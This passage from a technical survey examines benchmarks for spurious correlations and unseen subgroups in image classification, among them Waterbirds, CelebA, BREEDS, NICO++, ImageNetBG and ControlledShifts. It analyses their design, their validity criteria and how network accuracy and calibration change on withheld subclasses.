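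The spurious correlation in MultiNLI was also already present in the data. Sagawa and colleagues sorted the dataset's sentence pairs by whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Because the official leaderboard doesn't show accuracy for each group, they reshuffled the data and set aside half of it for validation and testing.

CXRMultisite combines chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston and one in Stanford. The class is pneumonia and the attribute is the hospital. Its creators subsampled the two collections so that the hospital correlated with the diagnosis. A network could then do well by recognising the hospital's equipment.

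Yang and colleagues list 338,134 training images, with 299,089 in the largest group and 574 in the smallest. These sizes are consistent with taking nine tenths of the images without pneumonia from Boston and nine tenths of those with pneumonia from Stanford. The other two groups, both from Stanford, would then have about 33,200 images without pneumonia and 5,200 with it.

### How unlike the three datasets are

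The table compares the association between class and attribute in the three training sets. The odds ratio is the odds of a class under one attribute value divided by its odds under the other. In Waterbirds, for example, it is 1,057/184 divided by 56/3,498. The figures for CXRMultisite use the 90:10 rule.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mutual information | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
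| Odds ratio | about 360 | about 15 | about 81 |
| Training accuracy of always predicting the commoner class | 77% | 85% | 98% |
| Best training accuracy from the attribute alone | 95% | 85% | 98% |

Normalised mutual information depends on how common each class is as well as on the strength of the correlation. It is similar for CelebA and CXRMultisite, and far lower for both than for Waterbirds. The second set of cows and camels had the same 90:10 split as CXRMultisite and scored 0.53. CXRMultisite scores only 0.13 because fewer than 2% of its images show pneumonia. The uncertainty about the class is therefore only about an eighth of a bit, and knowing the hospital can't reduce it much. The odds ratio doesn't depend on how common each class is, and it is much higher for CXRMultisite than for CelebA.

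The last two rows show how much a model could gain from the attribute alone. In Waterbirds, a model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time, against 77% for one that always predicts "landbird". In the other two datasets, the most likely class is the same whatever the attribute. About three quarters of the women in CelebA are not blond, and only about one in seven of the Stanford images shows pneumonia. The attribute can still change a model's prediction when the other evidence is unclear. But a model that fails on blond men may also just predict the rarer class too seldom, and one would need its accuracy on blond women to distinguish the two explanations.

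Most of these benchmarks contain more than one kind of shift. Yang and colleagues list four of their twelve datasets as having spurious correlation. Of these, Waterbirds and CXRMultisite also have attribute and class imbalance, and CelebA also has class imbalance. Only MetaShift, in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, has spurious correlation alone. Yang and colleagues list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance alone, although Sagawa and colleagues chose it as an example of spurious correlation.

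### Whether the benchmarks agree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for a range of training methods. Across methods, scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA, and negatively with scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in six contexts such as grass, rock and water. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied about equally on these two datasets, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so a ceiling effect on one of them doesn't explain the disagreement.

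The two datasets have different shifts, which may explain part of the disagreement. NICO++ has groups without any training images, and Yang and colleagues don't mark it as having spurious correlation. There is no obvious reason why teaching a model to ignore a familiar background would help there. The weak agreement between Waterbirds and CelebA is harder to dismiss, because researchers routinely use both for the same purpose.

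Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- ERM failure: ordinary training leaves clear differences in accuracy between groups.
- Discriminative power: different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

They measure the first two with standard deviations. The third needs a measure of similarity, and mutual information is unsuitable because it ignores what a network can learn. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with noise, the recorded association would stay the same, but no network could exploit it. Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained networks:

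$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

Here $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained by ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same kind of network trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. A high $K$ means reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. Bell and colleagues take this as a sign that the spurious correlation makes the task difficult.

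The measure $K$ passed several checks. Adding noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds lowered $K$, and adding noise to the birds raised it. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, had the same $K$ as the original. The convergent validity score measures how steeply a benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference in $K$ grows.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups under ERM (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent validity | Criteria met |
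|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | All three |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | All three |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | All three |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | All three |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | First two |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | None |

CivilComments, a set of internet comments sorted by toxicity, and Colored MNIST also passed. Bell and colleagues did not test CXRMultisite. They criticise the adoption of MultiNLI as a spurious-correlation benchmark, since its makers intended it for something else. ImageNetBG, which uses ImageNet photographs to study reliance on backgrounds, is a similar case, because Yang and colleagues mark it only for attribute generalisation.

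The criteria have no fixed thresholds. MetaShift passes on discriminative power with a spread of 2.95 points, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. $K$ also probably does not isolate spurious correlation. Weighting by group size gives more weight to rare classes as well as rare combinations, so class imbalance can raise $K$. CheXpert has a slightly higher $K$ than Waterbirds, although Yang and colleagues mark it as having only attribute and class imbalance. The same effect may help explain why CelebA has a very high $K$ despite its low normalised mutual information.

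Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to average results only over valid benchmarks or, better, to compute $K$ for their own data and pick the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. They tested both approaches by treating each dataset in turn as the new problem. Averaging over valid benchmarks picked a better method than averaging over all benchmarks in six of nine cases. Using the benchmark with the closest $K$ gave the best result in five of eight cases, counting a tie.

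The gains were often small. On Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from around the world used as a realistic test, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.7% to 59.3%. In another of the five cases, the closest benchmark to Waterbirds was Citybirds, which is nearly a copy of it. The advice requires group labels, and $K$ becomes less reliable when those labels contain errors. $K$ also depends on the network, so it can't be compared between image and text benchmarks.

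CelebA passes all three criteria, but they still think nobody should use it for benchmarking. Its gender labels are an outside annotator's judgement between two categories, which they consider potentially harmful to people who fit neither.

### Features learned later, and more groups

Waterbirds and CelebA are also similar in ways that may make existing methods look better than they are. Both have two classes and four groups, and networks learn the misleading attribute very early in training. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023, since revised) introduced two datasets to vary these conditions.

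SpuCoSun reverses the roles in Waterbirds, so that the scene is the class and an object in it is the attribute. Its four classes are recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure scenes. An image generator produces the objects, and Spawrious, another benchmark from 2023, also uses one. In training, 98.5% of the recreational scenes contain sports equipment, and each of the other three kinds of object appears in 0.5%. The other classes follow the same pattern with fruit and vegetables, baked goods, and containers. Pairing each of the four classes with each of the four kinds of object gives sixteen groups.

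The dataset has two versions that differ only in how varied the objects are. The sports equipment is always a golf ball in the fast version, but it may be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball in the slow version. A network takes longer to learn the more varied category, but it still learns the object before the scene.

With ERM, worst-group accuracy was lower on the fast version (21.9%) than on the slow one (29.3%). Two of three group-inference methods did better on the fast version. These methods train a first network by ERM, use it to guess which training examples belong to rare groups, and then give those examples more weight. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 63.5% on the fast version and 55.8% on the slow one, and SPARE's was 66.3% and 62.2%. The third method, EIIL, did slightly better on the slow version, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

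Joshi and colleagues attribute the drop to how these methods find rare groups. The methods depend on the network relying almost entirely on the spurious feature early in training, which makes the exceptions stand out. If the feature is slow to learn, the network already uses some core features by then, and the methods group more of the exceptions with the ordinary examples. In support of this explanation, all three methods that receive the true group labels did at least as well on the slow version as on the fast one. The slow feature therefore seems harder to detect but not harder to correct.

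The second dataset, SpuCoAnimals, has four classes and eight groups. Landbirds are associated with land and waterbirds with water, as in Waterbirds, while small dogs are associated with indoor scenes and big dogs with outdoor ones. Joshi and colleagues compared SpuCoAnimals with SpuCoSun and three older datasets. Averaged over methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 percentage points on datasets with four groups, nearly 10 on the one with eight and 18 on the one with sixteen.

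As the paper acknowledges, this is a trend across datasets and not a controlled experiment, because changing the number of groups also changes how hard the features are to learn. Chance also adds to the trend. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images in each group, so if a model's true accuracy were 70% in all sixteen groups, the lowest measured accuracy would still be about 5 points below that on average. Chance therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the 18-point gap.

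The effect of the number of classes is a little easier to isolate, because SpuCoAnimals has more classes than UrbanCars, an older dataset with two, but the same number of groups. On UrbanCars, a method's worst-group accuracy had almost no relation to its average accuracy, while on SpuCoAnimals, methods with better worst-group accuracy tended to have clearly lower average accuracy. Joshi and colleagues suggest that with more classes, the few exceptions to the spurious correlation that a method repeats in training have to be good examples of their class, because the model relies heavily on them to learn what the class looks like.

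## How benchmarks keep groups out of training

Every group in Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoSun has at least a few training images. To test a model on groups that have none, a benchmark's builders need to know which group each example belongs to, and they need examples of the groups they leave out of training. Most image collections label only the class. Builders have worked around the missing group labels in several ways, and what they withhold varies widely between benchmarks.

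### New subclasses of familiar classes

Santurkar and colleagues built BREEDS from ImageNet's existing labels. ImageNet sorts its photographs into 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. If the model only has to predict "dog", each breed becomes a subpopulation that is already labeled, so nobody has to edit photographs or take new ones.

Merging classes into superclasses requires a hierarchy. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, but WordNet's hierarchy is poorly suited to this purpose. Some of its categories contain things that don't look alike, such as umbrellas and roofs, which are both "coverings". Some branches are more detailed than others, and the dog branch is 25 times the size of the cat branch. A category can also have several parents, which makes superclasses overlap. In an earlier automatic grouping based on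 WordNet, "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 ImageNet classes.

Santurkar and colleagues repaired the hierarchy by hand. They deleted categories that convey nothing visual, merged redundant levels, and added dummy parents to move categories down to the same depth as comparable ones. "Dog", for example, is now at the same depth as "cat" and "flower". They also dropped ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere in the hierarchy. Every category now has one parent, and categories at the same depth are about equally specific.

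The rest is automatic, and the published version of the paper gives it as pseudocode:

1. Choose a depth and, if wanted, a branch such as living things. Each category at that depth with enough ImageNet classes below it becomes a superclass, which is what the model must predict.
2. Draw the same number of subclasses at random for every superclass.
3. Put a random half of them in training and the other half in the test set.

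Four tasks came out of this.

| Task | Branch | Depth | Superclasses | Subclasses of each in training | Subclasses of each in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | Everything | 3 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Entity-30 | Everything | 4 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Living-17 | Living things | 5 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Non-living-26 | Non-living things | 5 | 26 | 2 | 2 |

In Living-17, for example, the training dogs are bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the test dogs are Great Pyrenees and papillons. The training bears are sloth bears and American black bears, and the test bears are polar bears and brown bears.

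The subclass is the attribute here, and every test subclass is an unseen attribute value. For example, no papillon appears in training under any label. The training subclasses don't appear in the test set either, so the total variation distance between the two sets of proportions is 1, the largest possible. As with snow, the additive method for missing combinations can't help, because no chain connects a papillon to anything in the training data.

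The test subclasses vary a lot in how closely they resemble the training subclasses, though. Six of the ten test mammals in Entity-13 are breeds of dog, including the beagle and the pug, and the training mammals include three other breeds. Another test mammal, the armadillo, doesn't look much like anything in training. Santurkar and colleagues controlled this variation by building easier splits, in which the training and test subclasses share a parent, and harder ones, in which they come from distant parts of the hierarchy. Networks lost considerably more accuracy on the harder splits.

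Subclasses also differ in attributes besides the object's appearance, such as background. Polar bears differ from black bears in colour, and most photographs of them probably also show snow or ice. If a network fails on polar bears, the score alone is not enough to tell whether the animal or the scenery caused the failure.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. In Entity-30, the training fruits are strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, while the test fruits are buckeyes, corn, ears of corn and acorns, which are fruits in the botanical sense but which few people would call fruits. The test half of "footwear" in the same task includes knee pads and Christmas stockings. A network that doesn't label an acorn as a fruit has hardly failed to generalise in the same way as one that fails to recognise a papillon as a dog.

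The method also works without a hierarchy of classes. Santurkar and colleagues suggest splitting product reviews by brand, driving footage by location or CelebA by facial attributes. They also mention one earlier, hand-built test of "subtype robustness" that used ImageNet classes outside the standard 1,000. Those classes are no longer publicly available.

### Whether people can do the task

A random split might make the task impossible, because the test subclasses might share no visible features with the training subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues used paid annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check whether the task could be solved.

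Each annotator saw two groups of 20 photographs, each taken from the training subclasses of a different superclass. The groups had no names, so annotators had to work out what the photographs in each had in common. They then assigned 12 new photographs to one group or the other. These showed test subclasses in the main condition and more examples of the training subclasses in a control condition. Each superclass was paired with three others chosen at random, and three annotators judged each pairing. For Living-17, this gave about 1,800 judgements per condition.

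The annotators' accuracy dropped only slightly from the training subclasses to the test subclasses, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the confidence interval. Even without shift, they were more accurate on these superclasses than on comparable ones from the unrepaired WordNet, which suggests that the repair was worthwhile. When the best network also had to choose between only two superclasses, it was more accurate than the annotators on the training subclasses but less accurate on the test subclasses.

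This is decent evidence that the superclasses are visually coherent, but weaker evidence that the training images are enough to solve the task. Even with the word "dog" hidden, annotators who see bloodhounds and Pekinese think of dogs, and they already know what other dogs look like. A network trained from scratch on the same images lacks this knowledge, and many rules that fit its training data would exclude a papillon. The small drop in human performance shows that people have a good assumption from outside the training images, which lets them generalize to unseen subpopulations.

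Choosing between two groups also hides doubtful labels. An acorn obviously belongs with strawberries if the alternative is pianos, but less obviously if the alternative is Entity-30's vegetables. Each superclass is paired with only three of the other 29, chosen at random, so most are never compared with the one they most resemble, whereas a network normally has to choose among all 30.

### Living-17 in a larger benchmark

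Yang and colleagues included Living-17 among their twelve datasets, with the same halves of the subclasses for training and testing. The sizes they list match this split: there are 44,200 training and validation images, or 1,300 for each of the 34 training subclasses, and 1,700 test images, or 50 for each of the 34 test subclasses.

They describe the attribute as difficult to define in this dataset and list it as not available. Each group is therefore a whole superclass, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the worst superclass. If a network recognised every Great Pyrenees and no papillon, it would score 50% on dogs, and that score would not show that it had failed on every papillon. The subclass labels exist, so the groups could be defined by subclass instead.

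Yang and colleagues trained the Living-17 networks from scratch, whereas for the other image datasets they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet contains labelled photographs of every test subclass in Living-17. A pretrained network would therefore already have been trained on photographs labelled as papillons, for example, and the group would be absent only from the last stage of its training.

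### Missing pairs in NICO++

NICO++ began as a benchmark for domain generalisation. Yang and colleagues used only its training data, which have 60 classes and six contexts: autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock and water. That makes 360 pairs of class and context. They set aside 25 images of each pair for validation and 50 for testing, and trained on the rest. If a pair had fewer than 75 images, they removed it from training and used its images for validation and testing.

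They don't give the number of pairs they removed, but the sizes of the validation and test sets give a lower bound. If all 360 pairs had 25 validation images and 50 test images, the two sets would hold 27,000 images. They hold 26,209, which is 791 fewer. Each pair can account for at most 75 of the missing images, so at least 11 pairs must have been too small. The true number is probably higher, since most small pairs would have some images and so account for fewer than 75. The largest pair has 811 training images.

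Suppose bicycles in water were one of the small pairs. Training would still contain bicycles on grass and on rock, and plenty of other things in water. The NICO++ conversion therefore tests missing combinations, a much milder form of absence than in Living-17, although Yang and colleagues classify both as attribute generalisation. Most of the grid is filled in, so training almost certainly contains the chain that Mahajan and colleagues' additive method needs, from bicycle to grass, from grass to some other class, and from that class to water.

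The overlap between contexts makes it milder still. A photograph labelled "outdoor" may also show grass or water, and one labelled "dim" could have been taken anywhere. Some of the withheld combinations may therefore appear in training under another context's label.

A more serious weakness is how the pairs are chosen. BREEDS withholds subclasses at random, so the training and test halves should be about equally hard on average. In NICO++, a pair is absent from training because the collectors found few photographs of it, perhaps because the combination is odd. Pictures of bicycles in water, for example, would presumably show them half submerged or at unusual angles. A low score could therefore result from the pictures being strange rather than from the pair being absent from training, and there are too few images to test this by moving some into training.

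The worst group in NICO++ isn't necessarily one of the withheld pairs, because most groups do have training images and the dataset also has class and attribute imbalance. Its headline score therefore doesn't isolate performance on the absent groups.

### ImageNetBG and the source of its backgrounds

The third dataset that Yang and colleagues use for attribute generalisation shows objects on swapped backgrounds. The images come from *Noise or Signal*, in which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks depend on backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and made several altered versions of the test images, each with 450 images per class.

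ImageNetBG uses the MIXED-RAND version. To make it, Xiao and colleagues cut each object out with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, and pasted it onto the background of an image from a random class. They made each empty background by covering the original object with tiled copies of the largest strip of the image outside the box around that object. Yang and colleagues train on 183,006 unaltered photographs of the nine classes and test on these composites. They call this a form of attribute generalisation because "we do not observe test backgrounds during training".

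The individual backgrounds are new to the network, as they would be in any test set of new photographs, but the kinds of background are familiar because they come from the same nine classes as the objects. For example, a dog in the test set may stand in front of foliage from a picture of an insect, and the training set has many pictures of insects on similar foliage. The network hasn't seen that kind of background with a dog.

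Yang and colleagues define the attribute in ImageNetBG as the background's label, which the dataset doesn't record. If that label is the class of the image the background came from, there are 81 combinations of object and background. Training contains the nine in which the two match, and the other 72 are absent. Under this definition, object and background are perfectly correlated in training. The correlation is weaker in the pictures because different classes can have similar backgrounds. Birds and insects, for example, both sit on leaves. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on images with the objects removed classified about 40 to 50% of test images correctly, against 11% for guessing, so the background only partly predicts the class.

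Another version by Xiao and colleagues, MIXED-SAME, helps show what the composites measure. It gives each object the background of a different image from the same class. These composites have the same cut edges and equally unfamiliar individual backgrounds, but the background still suits the object. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, after training on each of two sets. The first is the larger set that ImageNetBG also uses. The second is about a quarter of the size and consists of MIXED-RAND composites, in which background and class are unrelated.

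| Test images | Trained on unaltered photographs | Trained on composites with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| New background, same class (MIXED-SAME) | 89.9% | 71.3% |
| New background, random class (MIXED-RAND) | 75.6% | 71.5% |

In the first column, accuracy falls by 20.7 points from the unaltered images to MIXED-RAND. Most of the drop, 14.3 points, comes from the mismatch between object and background. The other 6.4 come from replacing the background even with a suitable one, as in MIXED-SAME. In the second column, MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND are equally hard, as expected if the 14.3 points came from an association that the network learned in training.

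ImageNetBG is therefore mostly a test of background reliance, and is closer to Waterbirds than to Living-17. Xiao and colleagues use it that way, and found that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background led the network to predict the background's class. A test of attribute generalisation would have to withhold a whole kind of background from training, for instance by removing every photograph taken on snow.

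Bell and colleagues found that reweighting makes no difference on ImageNetBG, where their measure $K$ was close to zero. This is compatible with the previous point. The backgrounds have no labels, so the groups are presumably the nine classes, which are equally large. Weighting each example by the size of its group then gives every example the same weight, which is ordinary training. Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.8% for both methods. A $K$ near zero follows from the missing labels, whatever the network has learned about backgrounds.

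### Withholding one end of a scale

Breeds and contexts are discrete categories, but many attributes, such as how busy a road is, vary by degree. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) describes a general method for such attributes and applies it to trajectory prediction, where a model sees a few seconds of traffic and predicts where the road users will go next. The model outputs a path rather than a class, but the same way of keeping data out of training also applies to classification.

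The recipe has two parts. A characterisation function $c$ turns each driving scenario $s$ into a number or a list of numbers, and a splitting function $f$ uses the result to decide where the scenario goes:

$$f(c(s)) \in \{\text{seen}, \text{unseen}\}.$$

Models train and validate on the seen part, and the unseen part is for testing. Changing $c$ changes the attribute under test, and changing $f$ changes how one withholds it. Navarro and colleagues apply three versions to about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic:

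- EgoSafeShift gives each scenario a score for how much danger the car at its centre has to anticipate, and withholds the top 15%.
- BackgroundAgents counts the road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to that car's behaviour, and withholds the 15% of scenarios with the most. For testing, it also deletes those road users from the scenario, which ideally should leave the prediction for the car unchanged.
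- Environments turns each road map into a graph, summarises the graph's shape in a list of numbers, and clusters the results. It withholds the clusters that stand out most clearly from the rest. One withheld example is a fast, straight road with few crossings, while a typical training scene has several crossing roads and parking areas.

A fourth split, called Uniform, divides the same scenarios at random for comparison.

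Holding out every scenario above a threshold on a continuous score differs from holding out a breed, because scenarios just above the threshold are hardly different from those just below it. Much of the test set may therefore resemble the training data. The remaining scenarios score further above the threshold, sometimes far above it, and a model has to extrapolate to them. An average error over the top 15% combines both kinds of scenario. Plotting the error against the distance from the threshold would separate them.

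The BackgroundAgents results show how the choice of test scenarios can make a score harder to interpret. Wayformer, one of the networks compared, had an error of about 2.3 metres at the end of the path on both parts of the random split, counting the best of six predictions. On BackgroundAgents, the error rose 21%, from 2.43 metres on seen scenarios to 2.94 on unseen ones, but the share of predictions that led to a collision fell by 37%. That drop probably doesn't reflect safer predictions, because the test scenarios have had road users deleted from them, which leaves fewer things to hit.

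This also affects the benchmark's summary score. Navarro and colleagues define stability as a network's error on the random split divided by its error on the shifted one, so a value below 1 means the network does worse under the shift. They take the geometric mean of the ratios for the seen and unseen parts, then average the results over five measures of error. Wayformer's stability on BackgroundAgents is 0.917. Recalculating it from their figures gives values between 0.84 and 0.88 for four of the measures and about 1.14 for the collision rate. The high collision-rate value is a side effect of the deletions, and it raises the average enough to make the network look more stable than it was.

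Navarro and colleagues attribute all differences between the splits to the shift, because the underlying data are the same. That seems too strong. They trained each model once per benchmark, so they have no estimate of how much the results vary by chance. Splitting the data by one score also changes other properties that correlate with it. For example, scenarios with many road users may well have more lanes and slower traffic.

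### What a low score means

The table sets the designs side by side.

| Benchmark | What the builders withhold | How they choose it | Name for the attribute | Other possible reasons for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, including Living-17 | Half the subclasses of every class | At random | The subclass | Unusual subclasses in the test half; doubtful labels |
| NICO++ conversion | Some pairs of a familiar class and a familiar context | Fewer than 75 images | The context | Odd pictures; a worst group that does have training images |
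| ImageNetBG | Objects on backgrounds from other classes | By cutting and pasting | Only the class that the background came from, which isn't recorded | Reliance on backgrounds; visible cut edges |
| ControlledShifts | Scenarios at one end of a scale, or with distinctive road maps | By a threshold or by clustering | A score or a cluster | Scenarios that are harder in any case; deleted road users |

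We can blame a low score on a group's absence from training only if we know how well the model would have done with examples of that group in training. Santurkar and colleagues estimate this for BREEDS by training other networks directly on the test subclasses. This works because ImageNet has about as many photographs of the withheld subclasses as of the others. MIXED-SAME serves a similar purpose for ImageNetBG, but Yang and colleagues' conversion doesn't use it. The NICO++ conversion has no equivalent.

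The random split in ControlledShifts doesn't isolate the effect of a group's absence from training. It compares one model's error on the withheld end of the scale with another model's error on a random sample of scenarios. If dangerous traffic is harder to predict even with plenty of training examples, the first error would be higher even if absence had no effect. Testing the random-split model on dangerous scenarios it hadn't trained on would show how much of the increase comes from absence. For Environments, the comparison may instead understate the effect of absence, since a straight road is probably easier to predict than a junction.

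A low score is easier to act on when the attribute that defines the group can be named. If a network fails on papillons, someone can collect more photographs of papillons. A cluster of road maps is less helpful because someone first has to look at the maps and guess what they have in common.

Pretraining complicates all the image benchmarks except Living-17. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on NICO++ and ImageNetBG were pretrained on ImageNet, which very likely includes some of the combinations missing from NICO++ and certainly includes the photographs used to make ImageNetBG. Pretraining can change results by about as much as the effects under study. Xiao and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes lost 6.0 points from MIXED-SAME to MIXED-RAND, while one trained on the nine broad classes lost 14.3. In their tests, neither finer classes nor more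 images explained much of this gap.

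## How accuracy and confidence change on unseen groups

An ordinary image network loses roughly a third to a half of its accuracy on subclasses withheld from training. Santurkar and colleagues measured this in 2020 with six architectures, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121. They trained each network from scratch by ERM on the training half of a BREEDS task, then tested it on new photographs from both halves. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

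| Task | Training subclasses | Withheld subclasses | Withheld subclasses, last layer retrained | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% | 58% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% | 69% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% | 75% |

Architecture made little difference. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers scored within 2 points of each other on the withheld subclasses of every task, a difference hardly larger than the uncertainty in each figure. Across all six architectures, networks that were more accurate on the training subclasses tended to keep a larger share of that accuracy on the withheld ones, but none came close to being equally accurate on both.

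The fourth column comes from an experiment that tested which part of the network causes the failure. Most of a network's layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of them. Santurkar and colleagues kept the features fixed and refitted only the last layer, using photographs of the withheld subclasses. On Living-17, this recovered about four fifths of the lost accuracy. The features therefore already contained much of the information needed to recognise a papillon as a dog, but the weights fitted to bloodhounds and Pekinese didn't use it properly. Networks trained entirely on the withheld subclasses did better still, so the features also lacked some of the information needed.

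Retraining the last layer requires examples of the absent groups, so it can help locate the problem in a model but can't fix it when those examples are unavailable. The recovered figures are slightly inflated because Santurkar and colleagues picked the best of 13 learning rates by test accuracy. But after retraining, accuracy on the withheld subclasses was about the same across the easier and harder splits, which suggests that distance from the training subclasses hurts the last layer more than it hurts the features.

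Santurkar and colleagues also tried training methods designed to make networks robust to small changes in the image. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered slightly to raise its loss, moved ResNet-50's accuracy on the withheld subclasses from 62.5% to 63.0% on Entity-13 and from 58.2% to 56.0% on Living-17. Blanking out random blocks of the training images raised ResNet-18's accuracy on Living-17 from 58.2% to 59.6%, but the 95% confidence intervals extend more than 2 points either way. Two other methods lowered the same network's accuracy substantially, to 46.2% when random noise was added to the training images and to 44.0% when the images were redrawn in the style of paintings to discourage reliance on texture. In the published version of the paper, they add that the gains from such training are much smaller here than for corrupted images, so absent subclasses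 may need different methods.

### Expected calibration error

A drop in accuracy is less dangerous if the network's confidence drops with it, because users can then set aside the low-confidence predictions. Confidence here means the highest probability the network assigns to any class. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right.

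The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $n$ test predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_m$ by confidence, compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there, and averages the differences, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{m} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\right|.$$

If a tenth of the predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 83% and an accuracy of 60%, that bin adds 2.3 points to the ECE. Because ECE uses the absolute gap in each bin, it can't be smaller than the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy. The two are equal unless some bins are overconfident and others underconfident.

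Su and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Their ResNet-50 on Living-17 gave these figures, in which "subtype" is their word for a subclass:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen subtypes | 89.2% | 93.4% | 4.2 points | 4.5 points |
| Unseen subtypes | 56.8% | 84.4% | 27.6 points | 27.6 points |

Accuracy fell by 32 points on the unseen subtypes, while average confidence fell by only 9. ECE on these subtypes equals average confidence minus accuracy, so the network was overconfident across practically the whole range of confidence. Each half of the test set has 1,700 images. A calibrated network with the same average confidence, 84.4%, would have made about 265 mistakes on the unseen half, but this one made about 734.

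### Five datasets, one pattern

Su and colleagues repeated the measurement on four families of datasets. ImageNet-25 has 25 broad classes, with 383 seen subtypes from the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes and 3,872 unseen subtypes from the larger ImageNet collection. They took Living-17 and Non-living-26 from BREEDS. In iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the classes are 25 biological orders and the subtypes are species, half of which were withheld from training. They used CIFAR-100, which has tiny images and 20 classes, as a check.

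The networks tested were AlexNet, two ResNets and two newer designs, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, although only AlexNet and ResNet-18 were used on CIFAR-100. Each network was trained from random parameters to predict only the broad classes. Images of unseen subtypes were not used to train the networks or to choose which version of each to keep, and they were used to adjust confidence only in one diagnostic test. The table gives results for ResNet-50, or ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, with seen subtypes first and unseen subtypes second.

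| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 6.2 → 33.8 |
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

Across all architectures, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-25 and BREEDS and by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist, while confidence fell by 2 to 16 points. Accuracy probably fell less on iNaturalist because its training set covers about 137 species per order on average, compared with two subtypes per class in the BREEDS tasks, so a withheld species is much more likely to have a close relative in training.

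ViT-B/16, one of the newest designs, had the largest rise in ECE on ImageNet-25 and Living-17. On Non-living-26, it had the highest ECE of all on unseen subtypes, 45.8 points, and was much less accurate than the ResNets on seen subtypes, at 63.2%. Vision transformers usually need a lot of data, and about 60,000 training images may be too few, so these results are weak evidence against the architecture itself.

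ECE depends on where the bins lie, and half of the unseen ImageNet-25 predictions fell into the highest bin. Su and colleagues therefore recomputed every gap with bins of equal size, which changed none by more than 0.7 points. They also used two measures that don't require bins, and the results agreed. Each published figure comes from a single training run, but a second run with different starting parameters gave very similar gaps.

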